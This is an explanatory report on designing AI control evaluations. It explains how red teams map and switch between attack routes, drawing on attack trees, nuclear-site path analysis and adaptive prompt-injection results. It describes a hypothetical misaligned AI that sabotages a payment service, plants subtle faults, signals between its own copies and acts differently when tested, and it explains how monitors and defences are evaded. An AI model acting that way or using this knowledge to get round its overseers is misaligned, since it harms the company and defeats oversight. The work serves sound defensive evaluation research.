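# Red teams that switch attack routes in AI control evaluations

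## What a control evaluation tests and why a blocked route changes the result

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system would prevent harm even if the system were trying to cause it. Developers let AI systems write code, run programs and handle confidential data, often with little supervision, but they cannot yet guarantee that these systems share their aims. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI "misaligned" when it tends to use its abilities against human intentions, and describes AI control, the field that deals with safeguards against such systems, as still at an early stage.

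The word "control" has an older, milder sense in engineering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes it as regulating a running system so that it behaves as desired despite disturbances. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm despite draughts. The paper treats highly capable systems that may try to undermine their own controls as a separate and harder problem. Unlike a draught, such a system may search for weaknesses in its controls.

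The nearest thing to an official definition comes from *Our Research Agenda* by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, which says that control evaluations "adversarially stress-test" how well the safeguards hold up. UK AISI explains elsewhere that a red team does this by using stand-in AIs and mock environments to simulate the deployment of a misaligned model. Safeguards against human misuse are not enough, because their designers did not build them to resist deliberate subversion by the AI.

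A control evaluation differs from a test of whether the system is hostile. UK AISI distinguishes between systems that are safe because they do not attempt serious harm and systems that are safe because they are unable to cause it. To test for hostility, evaluators give the system chances to misbehave and watch what it does. Good conduct in such a test is weak evidence, because models increasingly recognise tests and, as Bengio and colleagues report, may act differently in them than in real use. In a control evaluation, the testers assume the system is hostile and have a red team supply the hostile behaviour, so neither a pass nor a failure shows whether the system itself is hostile. The result depends on the red team's skill and persistence. If the team stopped at the first blocked route, the evaluators have learned only about that route.

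### Routes, blocks and switching

Red teams come from computer security, where a red team "simulates adversary attacks" to help defenders (*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, 2025). In a control evaluation, the team (people, models or a mixture) plays the AI system. Bengio and colleagues see a red team's main advantage over a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, as its freedom to adapt to the particular system under test, but a team that doesn't adapt loses that advantage.

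A route is a way of reaching a given harm, distinguished from other routes by the set of safeguards the attacker has to pass. In a warehouse theft, for example, a thief who forges a pass and one who borrows a pass are using the same route, because both have to get past the guard at the front gate. Entering through the loading dock, which has a lock and a camera but no guard, is a different route, even if the same thief takes the same goods.

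A block is a safeguard that makes one attack route always or nearly always fail. Switching is when an attacker moves to another route after a block. Economists call this behaviour substitution, and criminologists call it displacement.

In a static test, the red team fixes its attacks before it knows the safeguard, while in an adaptive test it knows the safeguard and changes its attack in response. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), a study of attacks that reveal whether a given text was in a model's training data, similarly contrasts a fixed attack, tried again once the defence is in place, with an attacker who knows the defence and alters the method. The adaptive attackers in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) have less information, because they see only how their attempts turned out and revise from there. Static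 results can mislead badly. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had red teamers design attacks for one particular model, the success rate rose from 11% to 81%, according to its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

An adaptive test does not necessarily cover switching between attack routes. The attackers in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* repeatedly rewrite the malicious instructions that they plant in an AI agent's data, on the same suites of tasks. This persistence improves on a fixed list of attacks, but a red team can keep devising new attacks along one route without ever trying another.

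### A worked example

Suppose three routes lead to the same harm. Attacks succeed 40% of the time by route A, 10% by route B, and 30% by route D, which nobody has tested. The developer adds a safeguard that cuts the success rate on A to 2% and leaves the other two unchanged. How much safer is the system?

| What the attacker does | Success before | Success after | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
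| Repeats A whatever happens | 40% | 2% | 95% |
| Takes the better of A and B | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| Takes the best of A, B and D | 40% | 30% | 25% |

Every row describes the same system and safeguard. A tester who repeats the old attack on A will correctly report a 95% fall. But a real attacker who finds A blocked and knows about D will still get through 30% of the time.

Route D was available before the safeguard, but it had no effect on the risk because an attacker with a 40% route has no use for a 30% one. An untested route can therefore go unnoticed for a long time and then matter a great deal once somebody fixes the obvious problem. Against this attacker, the safeguard's whole benefit came from lowering A's success rate from 40% to 30%, and lowering it further to 2% doesn't help until someone deals with D. If D had succeeded 50% of the time, the safeguard on A would not have reduced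 the risk at all.

In general, write $p_i$ for the success rate of route $i$. An attacker who knows these rates and gets one attempt will take the largest, so the risk is

$$R = \max(p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n),$$

and the proportional fall in risk is $1 - R_{\text{after}}/R_{\text{before}}$. Against an attacker that chooses, the best remaining route sets the risk.

A test of one route therefore gives only a lower bound on the risk. Ignoring sampling error, the evaluators can conclude from the 2% on A that the risk is at least 2%. Someone who wants assurance needs an upper bound, and this test doesn't provide one. Testing B as well raises the lower bound to 10%, but it remains only a lower bound as long as some route is untested.

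The measured percentage fall also usually makes the new safeguard look better than it is. This holds if the safeguard doesn't affect the untested routes, as in the example. If it hampers them as well, the true fall can be larger than the measured one. The bound on the level of risk holds in both cases, so a report can more safely give the success rate that remains on each route than a percentage improvement.

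### How far the rule holds

The formula rests on a simple attacker, and it's worth seeing what happens with others.

An attacker who does not know the success rates may choose a poor route. One who picks among A, B and D at random succeeds about 27% of the time before the safeguard and 14% after it, so the maximum success rate overstates the risk. It also overstates the risk if switching routes takes the attacker too much effort, but that claim needs separate evidence.

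The success rate of the best remaining route is a cautious estimate for an attacker with one attempt, but it is too low for an attacker who can try more than once. If an attacker tries each of the three routes once, with independent chances and no penalty for failure, he succeeds at least once 62% of the time before the safeguard and 38% after it, compared with 30% for the best remaining route alone. Repetition on its own also raises the success rate. When CAISI tried each of five hijacking tasks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

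The average success rate over routes is a poor substitute for the maximum. After the safeguard, the average of A, B and D is 14%, which is correct only for an attacker who chooses at random. The 57% in the CAISI experiment was also an average over five tasks, some of which succeeded far more often and others far less. The tasks also differed in how much damage they would do, so it makes sense to compare success rates only among routes to the same harm. A 10% chance of a stolen database may well be worse than a 60% chance of a stray email.

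Layered safeguards protect only against an attacker who meets them. Developers may already rely on several layers so that no single failure is fatal, an approach that Bengio and colleagues recommend and call defence in depth. If two independent safeguards on one route each let one attack in five past, an attacker who has to pass both succeeds 4% of the time. A third safeguard on that route does nothing to stop an attacker who takes another route, whereas a safeguard at a point both routes pass through protects against either.

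Can a defender ever close everything? Some theory bears on this. Game theorists speak of a Stackelberg game when one side commits first and the other sees the move before replying, which is the position of a developer who installs a safeguard and then faces an attacker. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) works with a set $\mathcal{X}$ of all possible attacks and writes $D(C)$ for those that a defence $C$ covers. A class of defences is incomplete if

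$$\mathcal{X} \setminus D(C) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } C \text{ in the class},$$

in other words if every defence in it misses at least one attack. The paper credits an early result of this kind to Vassilev, who proved that no fixed filter can catch every possible prompt that violates a given policy. The attack that gets through need not stay the same, either. It can change as the defence improves.

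If the set of attacks is finite, the defence will eventually cover all of it, provided that the defender sooner or later repairs the defence against each attack and never loses coverage it already has. Coverage is complete after the latest of the finitely many repairs. This is a good reason to count routes instead of individual attacks. An attack can be worded in endless ways, but if routes differ only in which safeguards they must pass, $n$ safeguards allow at most $2^n$ routes, and usually far fewer that reach the attacker's goal.

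For the result to apply to routes as well as attacks, though, a developer needs to have a complete list of routes, block every variation of each one, and be sure that no repair reopens an old route. The developer in the example doesn't meet the first condition, because D is not on the list.

### Three questions that reports merge

A result such as "The new safeguard reduced attack success by 95%" can depend on how much work the red team did as well as on the system. Readers need to know whether the safeguard blocked the route, whether the red team then looked for others, and whether it looked widely enough. In the example, evaluators who consider only the blocked route estimate the remaining risk at 2%. Those whose red team moves on to route B estimate it at 10%, and only those whose red team also finds route D estimate it at 30%.

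It is easiest to establish whether the safeguard blocked route A. The red team attacks A again, preferably with attacks adapted to the safeguard, and counts how many succeed. More attempts make the count more precise, but no number of attempts on A provides information about route B.

Evaluators can tell from the record whether the team tried another route after A stopped working, and whether its instructions, time and access allowed it to. A team told to test only the new safeguard isn't being dishonest when it does so, but the evaluators should then report that success on route A fell from 40% to 2% and that the team attempted no other route, rather than report that risk fell by 95%.

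It is much harder to judge whether the team searched widely enough, because the evidence concerns what the team did not do. A red team that switches from A to B and stops there still misses the route that matters. Its coverage is too low, where coverage means the share of the routes open to a real attacker that the red team tried competently. The number of attempts does not measure coverage. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models and broke every model at least once, but we cannot tell from those totals how many different routes they tried. Bengio and colleagues point out that a red team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all affect which risks the team finds. They also warn that finding no risk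 does not mean the risk is low, especially when the team had limited access or resources. Statistical methods can estimate how much a search has missed, but they have limits too.

The same problem arises when a developer uses the result in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UK AISI sketched a safety case for a hypothetical AI agent inside a company, where the harm was a leak of sensitive data. The argument holds only if the red team drew out the model's full ability to leak data, the safeguards work at least as well in deployment as in the test, and the developers are conservative when they turn test results into a probability. A 95% fall in attack success on route A does not establish that the red team was adequate. If the developers start their calculation from 2% when the attacker's best route succeeds 30% of the time,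 conservative adjustments later will not help much.

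## Name the harm and map the routes that lead to it

The developer in the worked example misjudged the remaining risk because nobody had listed route D. A list compiled from published attacks includes only what people have already tried, and they mostly try what their training has prepared them for.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, recounts that academic cryptographers spent about two decades judging systems by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines and found that nearly all of it came from faulty implementations, deployment mistakes and abuse of human procedures, so a longer list of mathematical attacks would not have helped the banks. Someone who started from the harm (money leaves an account without the owner's consent) and asked how it could happen would have considered bank staff and paperwork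 fairly soon.

Working backwards means stating the harm, asking what would have to happen just before it, and repeating the question for each answer until you reach things the attacker can do at the outset. This can map routes that nobody has ever used. Engineers at Sandia Laboratories, a US Department of Energy laboratory, did this for nuclear reactors. They drew fault trees for sabotage of a reactor and for a release during operation. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The engineers also drew a diagram of the intruder's way in.

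The harm needs a precise statement. Mantel and Probst (2019) argue that a single attacker goal allows several sensible criteria of success. Sabotage of a payment service, for example, could count as successful when the AI system writes faulty code, when an engineer accepts it, or when payments stop. If evaluators count the writing, no later check can prevent the harm and every reviewer looks useless, whereas counting the stopped payments gives review and testing a chance to prevent it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), part of a training course on nuclear security, uses the later point and counts an intruder as successful only once the whole mission is complete. "For more than an hour, customers cannot make payments" is a better statement of the harm than "The AI system sabotages our payment service", because an observer could check whether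 it happened.

### Attack trees

The best-known tool for working backwards is the attack tree, which Schneier (1999) proposed for computer security in *Attack Trees*. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. Some branches are alternatives, any one of which is enough (Schneier calls these OR nodes). Others are steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them (AND nodes).

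Schneier's example is opening a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. The attacker can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner. One way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop, which works only if the attacker listens in on a conversation and the owner says the combination during it.

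Once the tree exists, the analyst can assign numbers to the lowest branches and use them to calculate values for the nodes above. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. For success rates, an OR node takes the highest rate among its branches if the attacker has one attempt, and an AND node takes the product of its branches' rates if the steps are independent.

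Schneier's invented costs for attacks on a safe show how an attacker switches routes. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the safe's owner pays that person more, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the attacker would rather hire thugs to threaten somebody, for $60,000. The owner has then raised the cost of a bribe by $60,000 but the cost of the cheapest attack by only $40,000.

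Attack trees also correct mistaken ideas about where the danger lies. Schneier drew one for PGP, an email encryption program, in which the attacker's goal was to read an encrypted message. Users worried about the length of the encryption key, but a longer key did nothing to stop much easier attacks in the tree, such as recording what the victim types.

Schneier advises building a tree by writing down the goals, thinking of every attack on each, repeating the process down the branches, and then giving the result to somebody else to add to. This can take months, and he admits that you may still forget an attack. A later textbook chapter with the same title, *Attack Trees* (2014), points out that analysts can use a tree either to find threats or to organise threats they have found by other means. Evaluators should know which of the two they have done, because a tree filled in from a list of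 published attacks looks more complete than the list but has the same gaps.

Evaluators can find each complete attack in an attack tree by choosing one branch at every OR node and all the branches at every AND node. They can then group the attacks into routes by the safeguards the attacks have to pass.

### Paths through a nuclear site

An attack tree doesn't represent time, but many safeguards depend on timing. The people who protect nuclear sites account for it with path analysis. The Sandia National Laboratories course represents a site as rings around a target, with a layer of protection between each ring and the next. Each layer consists of elements such as doors, walls and gates, and each element has some chance of detecting an intruder and delays him for some amount of time. A path is one way through all the layers.

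Detection helps only if the guards can arrive before the intruder finishes. The course therefore defines a critical detection point, the last sensor on a path at which the guards still need less time than the intruder does. Detections after that point come too late to count. Snell (2014) works through a path on which the guards need 120 seconds:

| Step on the path | Chance of detection | Seconds the intruder still needs | In time? |
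|---|---|---|---|
| Outer fence | 0.1 | 257 | Yes |
| Yard | 0.1 | 250 | Yes |
| Outer door | 0.6 | 205 | Yes |
| Building interior | 0.1 | 165 | Yes |
| Inner wall | 0.7 | 105 | No |
| Area around the target | 0 | 50 | No |
| Target | 1.0 | 50 | No |

The chance of interrupting the intruder is one minus the chance that all four timely sensors miss him, or

$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.71.$$

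The best sensors on the path don't affect this figure. The sensor at the target never misses, so the guards will always learn of the intrusion, but 29% of the time they will learn of it too late. Perfecting the sensor on the inner wall would not change the result. If the guards could get there in 100 seconds, however, detection at the inner wall would leave them enough time to respond, and the chance of interruption would rise to 0.91 without any new equipment.

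Guards who interrupt an intruder may still fail to stop him, so Sandia calculates the chance that the protection works by multiplying the chance of interruption by the chance that the guards then win. In another of Snell's examples, four guards are certain to interrupt seven intruders but have a 6% chance of beating them, so the protection works 6% of the time. Someone who tests a monitor on an AI system should likewise ask who receives the alarm and what that person can do about it.

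The most vulnerable path is the one where an attacker is least likely to be interrupted. The course rates the whole site by the path on which protection is least effective, which is the best-remaining-route rule from the defender's side. Software can now rank all the paths in a diagram, and *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process* (Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that simulate hundreds of attacks on a site. Analysts still have to supply the scenarios, and Byrum and colleagues mention red teams as one way to get them.

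### Two sensors and an intruder who chooses

How should a defender spend a limited budget when the intruder can see where it went? Asamov, Yamangil and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection*, study this for places such as stadiums, with an outer and an inner ring of sensors. The inner sensor gets a chance only at intruders whom the outer one missed, so on any path

$$\text{detection} = \text{outer} + \text{inner} \times (1 - \text{outer}).$$

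A hypothetical site has a north and a south entrance, both of which lead to the same inner checkpoint. The checkpoint catches 60% of the intruders who reach it. The outer sensor catches 50% of intruders at the north entrance and 20% at the south. The chance of detection is therefore $0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.80$ on the north path and $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.68$ on the south path. An intruder who knows this uses the south entrance, so the site's real detection rate is 68%.

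Now suppose the defender improves the north sensor from 50% to 90%, which raises detection on the north path to 96%. The intruder was never going to take that path, so his chance of being detected stays at 68% and the defender gains nothing.

The site's records could easily hide this. If nine in ten past intruders came from the north, the same upgrade raises average detection over past traffic from 79% to 93%. Asamov and colleagues begin with a model of roughly this kind, which takes the flow along each path as known and maximises the amount caught. For an adversary who watches and adjusts, they replace it with

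$$\max_{x,\,y}\ \min_{i,\,j}\ \bigl\{D_j(y_j) + D_i(x_i)\,\bigl(1 - D_j(y_j)\bigr)\bigr\}.$$

Here $y_j$ is the money spent on outer sensor $j$, $x_i$ is the money spent on the inner sensor $i$ behind it, and $D$ is the resulting detection rate. The intruder picks the path with the lowest detection rate (the minimum), and the defender divides each ring's fixed budget among its sensors to make that lowest rate as high as possible (the maximum). Past traffic does not appear in the formula, so the max-min solution did not change when Asamov and colleagues multiplied the flow at two of nine outer sensors by ten.

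If a point of outer detection costs the same at both entrances and the checkpoint stays at 60%, the max-min allocation sets both outer sensors to 35%. The probability of detection on each path is then $0.35 + 0.6 \times 0.65 = 74\%$. This lowers detection on the north path but makes the site more secure overall at no extra cost. The table compares this allocation with three ways of adding ten points of detection to the original layout.

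| Change | North path | South path | What the intruder faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 68% | 68% |
| Ten points on the north sensor | 84% | 68% | 68% |
| Ten points on the south sensor | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| Ten points on the shared checkpoint | 85% | 76% | 76% |
| Outer detection shared equally, nothing added | 74% | 74% | 74% |

New money is best spent on the checkpoint, partly because both paths run through it. Even counting only the south path, it would do more good there than at the south sensor, because 80% of southern intruders reach the checkpoint, while only 40% of the additional intruders caught by a better south sensor would otherwise have got past the checkpoint.

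Max-min does not always mean equal sensors. If each entrance had its own inner sensor, and the defender could shift inner detection as freely as outer, he could put all 70 points of outer detection in the north and split the inner detection into about 38 points in the north and 82 in the south. Detection would then be about 82% on both paths. Real sensors usually add less detection for each extra unit of money, which makes such uneven layouts less attractive. Asamov and colleagues allow for this in their detection curves.

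The inner rate in the formula has to be the rate for intruders who have already got past the outer sensor. Measuring each sensor separately and multiplying assumes that they fail independently. If the checkpoint catches everyone the south sensor would have caught, detection on the south path is 60% rather than 68%. Two monitors built on the same AI model could well miss the same attacks, and only testing them together would reveal this.

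### A map for a control evaluation

An AI system working inside a company is already past some of the outer layers of protection. Every nuclear threat assessment in the Sandia course includes an insider, whose knowledge, access and authority let them bypass part of the protection, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* compares misaligned AI to such an insider. The map should therefore start from the permissions the system has, rather than from the company's outer boundary.

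For the stopped payment service, a first map might contain a few broad classes:

| Class | Safeguards in the way | When detection comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Open sabotage | Limits on access, live monitoring | The damage will finish before anyone can step in |
| Subtle faults in delivered work | Review, testing | The work is in service and staff can't withdraw it in time |
| Signals between copies of the system | Checks on what copies can pass to each other | The copies have no further need to communicate |

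The last column keeps evaluators from comparing detection rates that mean different things. If open sabotage does its damage in five minutes, a monitor that catches 95% of it within half an hour may prevent very little of that damage. But a reviewer who takes two days to find a subtle fault may be fast enough if the company waits a week before using the work.

Unlike the other two classes, a signal between copies stops no payments by itself. It belongs under an AND node, as a step that could help several copies do what one copy could not. If the map wrongly showed signaling as a separate route to the harm, evaluators might test it alone, find that it did no damage, and dismiss it.

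### What counts as a separate route

These classes are too coarse for planning a test. If the company reviews only some kinds of work, "subtle faults in delivered work" covers at least two routes, because reviewed and unreviewed work are subject to different safeguards. Evaluators should split any class whose routes are subject to different safeguards.

Evaluators also need to know when to stop splitting routes. The Sandia course distinguishes paths from scenarios. A path lists the elements the intruder defeats and the general strategy used against each, such as force, stealth or deceit. A scenario adds what each intruder does at each moment, how they coordinate and what they carry. Designers can analyse paths early, but they need nearly finished site plans to analyse scenarios. A control evaluation can divide the work in much the same way, with evaluators mapping the routes and the red team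 writing the scenarios within each.

Sandia's paths are somewhat more specific than routes as defined here, because they include the strategy. At the warehouse, forged and borrowed passes count as one route, even though the guard may well spot forgeries more often. The simplest fix is to keep one route and rate it by its most successful attack. A scanner that rejects every forged pass then does not count as blocking the front gate as long as a borrowed pass still works. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends a similar way to record flaws that nobody can fully repair, with a class for the general weakness and separate entries for attacks that exploit it.

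How evaluators divide the attack routes changes the coverage figure. A red team that has tried routes A and B but not D has covered two routes out of three, or 67%. If someone relists A as eight variants, the same team has covered nine out of ten, or 90%, though D is still untested. Evaluators should settle the division before the test starts and explain any later change to it.

Routes that combine steps are easy to miss because each step can look harmless when tested alone. Suppose one warehouse employee can unlock the loading dock and another can switch off its camera. Neither can steal unseen alone, but together they can. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2025 guidance, *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, calls for testing both the individual components and the whole system. It also covers "blended" attacks, which combine a cyberattack with a physical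 one and can succeed even if every component passes its own test.

Testing every combination of steps soon becomes impossible, since ten steps make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Working backwards from the harm cuts this down, because only the combinations that end in the harm belong on the map. A defender can block a combined route by blocking any one of its necessary steps, so a step that many combined routes need is a good place for a safeguard. Signals between copies may turn out to be such a step.

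### What maps leave out

Critics of AI red teaming say its practitioners seldom draw such maps. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* lists among their common failures "ignoring easier paths to the same end" and looking only at the AI model. Its example is research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content) in which the researchers did not ask whether an attacker could find the same content with a web search. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) also complain that red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook how models, users and their surroundings interact.

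Both papers argue a position, but *From Firewalls to Frontiers* also cites figures, from a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on red teams in conventional cybersecurity. All the AI teams attacked an AI component, but none reported the early stages in which a security team scans a system and analyses its weaknesses. The conventional teams did report those stages, but none attacked an AI component. Published papers may be a poor guide to what companies do in private, but a developer who hires only one kind of team still has reason to expect its map to miss routes that the other kind would find.

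A threat model states which attackers, attacks and harms a test considers. Gaikwad calls one form of the problem the threat-model coverage gap, which is the difference between the population that the people who wrote the threat model had in mind and the population the system serves. Gaikwad put 75 harmful requests to one open-weight model in English and got no unsafe answers. The same requests in five other languages produced 35 unsafe answers out of 375. The experiment was small, and it relied on machine translation and on another model to judge the answers. The 375 requests were also the same 75 translated five times, so the result deserves less statistical confidence than the total suggests. Still, it shows that a perfect score in English could coexist with failures in other languages.

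The concept concerns languages and users, so applying it to attack routes is an extension, but the reasoning carries over well enough. Gaikwad argues that a threat model reflects the people who wrote it, and that an automated attacker confined to a fixed list will search the list harder without detecting that an entry is missing. Gaikwad also argues that developers can't rely on incidents after release to reveal missing entries, because they learn only of the incidents that somebody reports. Relying on incidents works even less well in a control evaluation, because a system that succeeds quietly leaves no incident to report, and one that succeeds on a large scale has already done the harm the evaluation was supposed to prevent.

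Company structure also creates gaps in the map. If each team lists the attacks on its own component, the map leaves out anything that no team owns. The gate staff list ways past the guard and the dock staff list ways past the lock, but no one lists ways in through the roof because no one is responsible for it. Combined routes are the most likely to be missed, because their steps usually belong to different teams.

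Other maps start from a list of safeguards and show how each could fail. Such a map can't include a route with no safeguards, even though an attacker would like that route best. Sandia National Laboratories gives a related warning in its description of PathTrace, a path analysis program, that a checklist of guards and security technologies doesn't show how well the whole system works.

Leaving out even one route can change the answer a good deal. In a simplified site from Snell's slides, an intruder crosses a fence that detects him 35% of the time, then enters the inner area by a door, through a wall or along a duct. The door detects 90% of intruders, the wall 99% and the duct 75%. Snell takes the lowest figure in each layer and gets a chance of interruption of $1 - 0.65 \times 0.25 = 0.84$. An analyst who overlooked the duct would have used the door's 90% and reported 0.935, so the share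 of intruders who get through would have come out at 6.5% instead of about 16%.

Schneier's advice to hand the tree to somebody else helps most when that person comes from outside the group that drew it. Gaikwad also argues for outside evaluators and asks benchmark makers to declare what they have excluded. A route map can declare its exclusions by marking routes as "no safeguard", "not tested" or "out of scope" instead of deleting them. Routes that nobody thought of will still be missing, and evaluators can estimate their number only statistically.

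## Decide what the red team knows and when it may change course

Mapping route D doesn't help if the rules of the test prevent the red team from trying it. Before the team starts, evaluators have to decide what it knows about the safeguards, what it learns from a failed attempt, how much effort it may spend, and whether it may take a different route for each task. Two groups that decide these differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

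### Tests that were adaptive in name

Researchers learned this first with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Many researchers proposed defences, and others soon broke them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and got round six completely and one partially.

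The obvious remedy was to ask for adaptive tests, and people who proposed defences began to supply them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defences had such a test in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by the time they wrote. They picked 13 defences from three leading conferences and circumvented every one, although almost all had come with an adaptive test. They reported on every defence they initially selected, so they didn't leave out any that held up. But they chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result can't give a failure rate for the whole field.

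These evaluations often went wrong because the people who built a defence reused an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting it to their own. Calling an attack "adaptive" in a report is therefore not enough, because readers need to know what the red team changed in response to the particular safeguard.

The same pattern appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025, presented at USENIX Security in 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an outsider hides in material an AI agent will read). Their success rates were above 90% against most of the 12, while most of the original reports had given rates near zero. The table gives some of their results for prompt injection, first with one standard attack and then with an automated search that revises its attacks.

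| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, standard attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Protect AI (detects suspicious text) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detects suspicious text) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (relies on a hidden prompt) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

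On GPT-5 Mini, the standard attack failed every time, even with no defence. Any defence on that model, even a useless one, would therefore have received a perfect score in a static test. The search succeeded on 75% of tasks.

The table also shows an exception to the headline result, since the search never reached 90% against GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting seems to have helped on that model, where the attack success rate fell from 75% to 47% with it. The Protect AI figure of 81% covers a slightly different set of tasks, so it doesn't show that the detector made things worse. Nasr and colleagues believed that a bigger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not demonstrate it. They also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside material, because their attack was bound to fail against these in most of the scenarios they had selected. They added that such defences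 suit only some tasks. So the 12 defences they tested are varied, but they don't represent everything a developer could build.

A later paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, also reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones against every type of defence tested on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

### Assume that the attacker knows the design

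In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Security engineers now apply this rule widely. A burglar can buy the same lock and take it apart, so the owner's security should depend on the key.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the rule to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They tell evaluators to assume that the attacker understands the defence completely, and they call success against an attacker who doesn't know of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum". The rule fits a control evaluation at least as well, because an AI system may have learned about its safeguards from its training data or from the company code it works on.

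Carlini and colleagues still allow the defender a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and the attacker cannot work it out by using the system. Suppose staff check one code change in ten, chosen at random each day. The red team should know this, but not which changes staff will pick tomorrow. A hidden list of words that trigger an alarm is a poorer secret, because an attacker can discover the words by seeing what sets off the alarm.

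On Llama 3.3 70B, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against the MELON defence 76% of the time when the attacker wasn't told about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the published paper and the code. Keeping the design secret lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but the defence still failed about three times in four. This result covers one defence on one model, and secrecy may matter more elsewhere.

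Evaluators who think secrecy adds protection can run the test with both an informed and an uninformed red team. Only the informed test measures the safeguard alone, because the other result also depends on how well the developer keeps secrets. Comparing the two results also helps check the red team's work. Extra knowledge should never make attackers weaker, because they can ignore it. If the informed team does clearly worse, the most likely explanation is a fault in its attack, and Carlini and colleagues recommend looking for such reversals.

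### Show the team why an attempt failed

A red team that isn't told why an attempt failed can't easily tell a blocked route from bad luck. Route A in the worked example used to succeed 40% of the time, so if nothing had changed, five failures in a row would have a probability of $0.6^5$, or about 8%. After five failures, the team has fair reason to suspect a new safeguard and try something else. If it can also see that the same alarm stopped each attempt, one or two failures may be enough.

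Published tests vary in how much the attacker knows. The attacker in *AttriGuard* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, gets a description of the defence and a summary of which of the agent's actions it blocked, but can't see inside the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, in which the attacker sees the model's internal workings, its outputs with numerical scores, or only its final outputs. In their own search, they found that knowing only whether each attempt succeeded wasn't enough. Without some sign of progress, they say, a search can't build on promising attempts and becomes more or less random. They therefore gave the search the target's responses and had another model rate each attempt from 1 to 10.

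An automated attacker pursues whatever earns a high rating. In one of the experiments, an attacker learned to raise its score in a way that revealed little about the defence. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked every reported success by hand. In a control evaluation, the rating can guide the search, but only the harm stated in the map (customers cannot make payments for more than an hour) should count as success.

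Feedback is of little use to a red team that can't act on it. A timetable that gives each route two days can keep the team on route A after it has plainly stopped working, or move the team off route B just as it begins to look promising. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) offers some evidence on fixed orders. It allowed up to five attempts on each harmful request, chosen from 30 known jailbreaks. Ranking the jailbreaks by past success gave a strong start, but the ranking became less reliable once the target had a new defence, and the results of earlier requests became particularly useful for reordering the list. The attackers could reorder it only between requests, so the experiment doesn't show what a team gains by changing course during a request.

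It seems sensible to let the red team leave a route when it thinks the route won't work and return to it later, and to have it record its reason each time. The notes take little effort and let evaluators distinguish routes the team tested and abandoned from routes it forgot.

### Let the team choose a route for each task

Suppose the red team faces ten tasks. Route A works on tasks 1 to 4 and route B works on tasks 4 to 6. The best single route succeeds on 40% of the tasks, but an attacker who uses A on the first four and B on the next two succeeds on 60%.

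Athalye and colleagues recommended the second way of counting for images. The tester runs many attacks and, for each image, counts the one that did best. Write $s_{ij} = 1$ if route $i$ works on task $j$ and $0$ if it doesn't, with $n$ tasks. The two measures are

$$\text{best single route} = \max_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{per-task measure} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \max_i s_{ij}.$$

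The per-task measure is never the lower of the two. How much higher it is depends on how much the routes overlap. If A succeeds on 40% of tasks and B on 30%, the per-task measure is 40% if A works everywhere B does, 60% if both work on 10% of tasks, and 70% if they never work on the same task. Readers can't tell which is true from the two success rates alone, so evaluators should publish the result for every route on every task.

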